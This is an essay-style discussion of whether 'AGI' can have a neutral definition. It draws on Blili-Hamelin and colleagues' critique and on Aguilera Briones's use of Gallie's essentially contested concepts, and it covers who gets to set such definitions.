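*Nature*'s readers, Nvidia's shareholders and OpenAI's partners all use the word "AGI", but they may want it for different purposes. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Salvaggio (2025), argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. They compare AGI to privacy and fairness, which people define differently partly because they have different values. They think such disagreement shows that people want different things from the technology, rather than being a mistake researchers should clear up, and that a definition that looks purely technical can hide this.

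They give OpenAI's economic definition as an example, because it measures success by the market value of work. They also criticise the presentation of Legg and Hutter's formula as neutral. This criticism has some force, because weighting simple environments more heavily is a choice, although that choice is hard to see as political. The criticism applies more clearly to leaving the ability to comfort someone off a list of tasks, or giving it the same weight as mathematics.

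Aguilera Briones reaches a similar conclusion. He borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so that competent speakers can keep disagreeing however much evidence they share. He doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, but he thinks the resemblance is close enough to predict that better systems alone won't end the argument. In his view, the complaint that strict definitions keep moving the goalposts may be fair, but it is about which definition should have authority and isn't evidence that a system has met a strict definition.

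He also worries about who makes that choice. A few companies, governments and benchmark designers write most of the definitions, and many countries that had no say in them use them to regulate and buy AI. Countries without large AI industries could still check imported definitions and refuse to adopt changes that don't serve them. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that his own research programme would benefit if governments followed this advice.

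Only part of the disagreement is about values. Once a regulator has decided that AGI should mean doing most paid work as well as people do, whether Astra meets the definition is a factual question, even if it is expensive to answer. Evidence can also affect the choice of criterion. A hospital might start to require understanding if tests of it predicted which systems fail on new cases. But no test could establish whether a patient who receives bad news also needs to hear it from someone who understands what it means.
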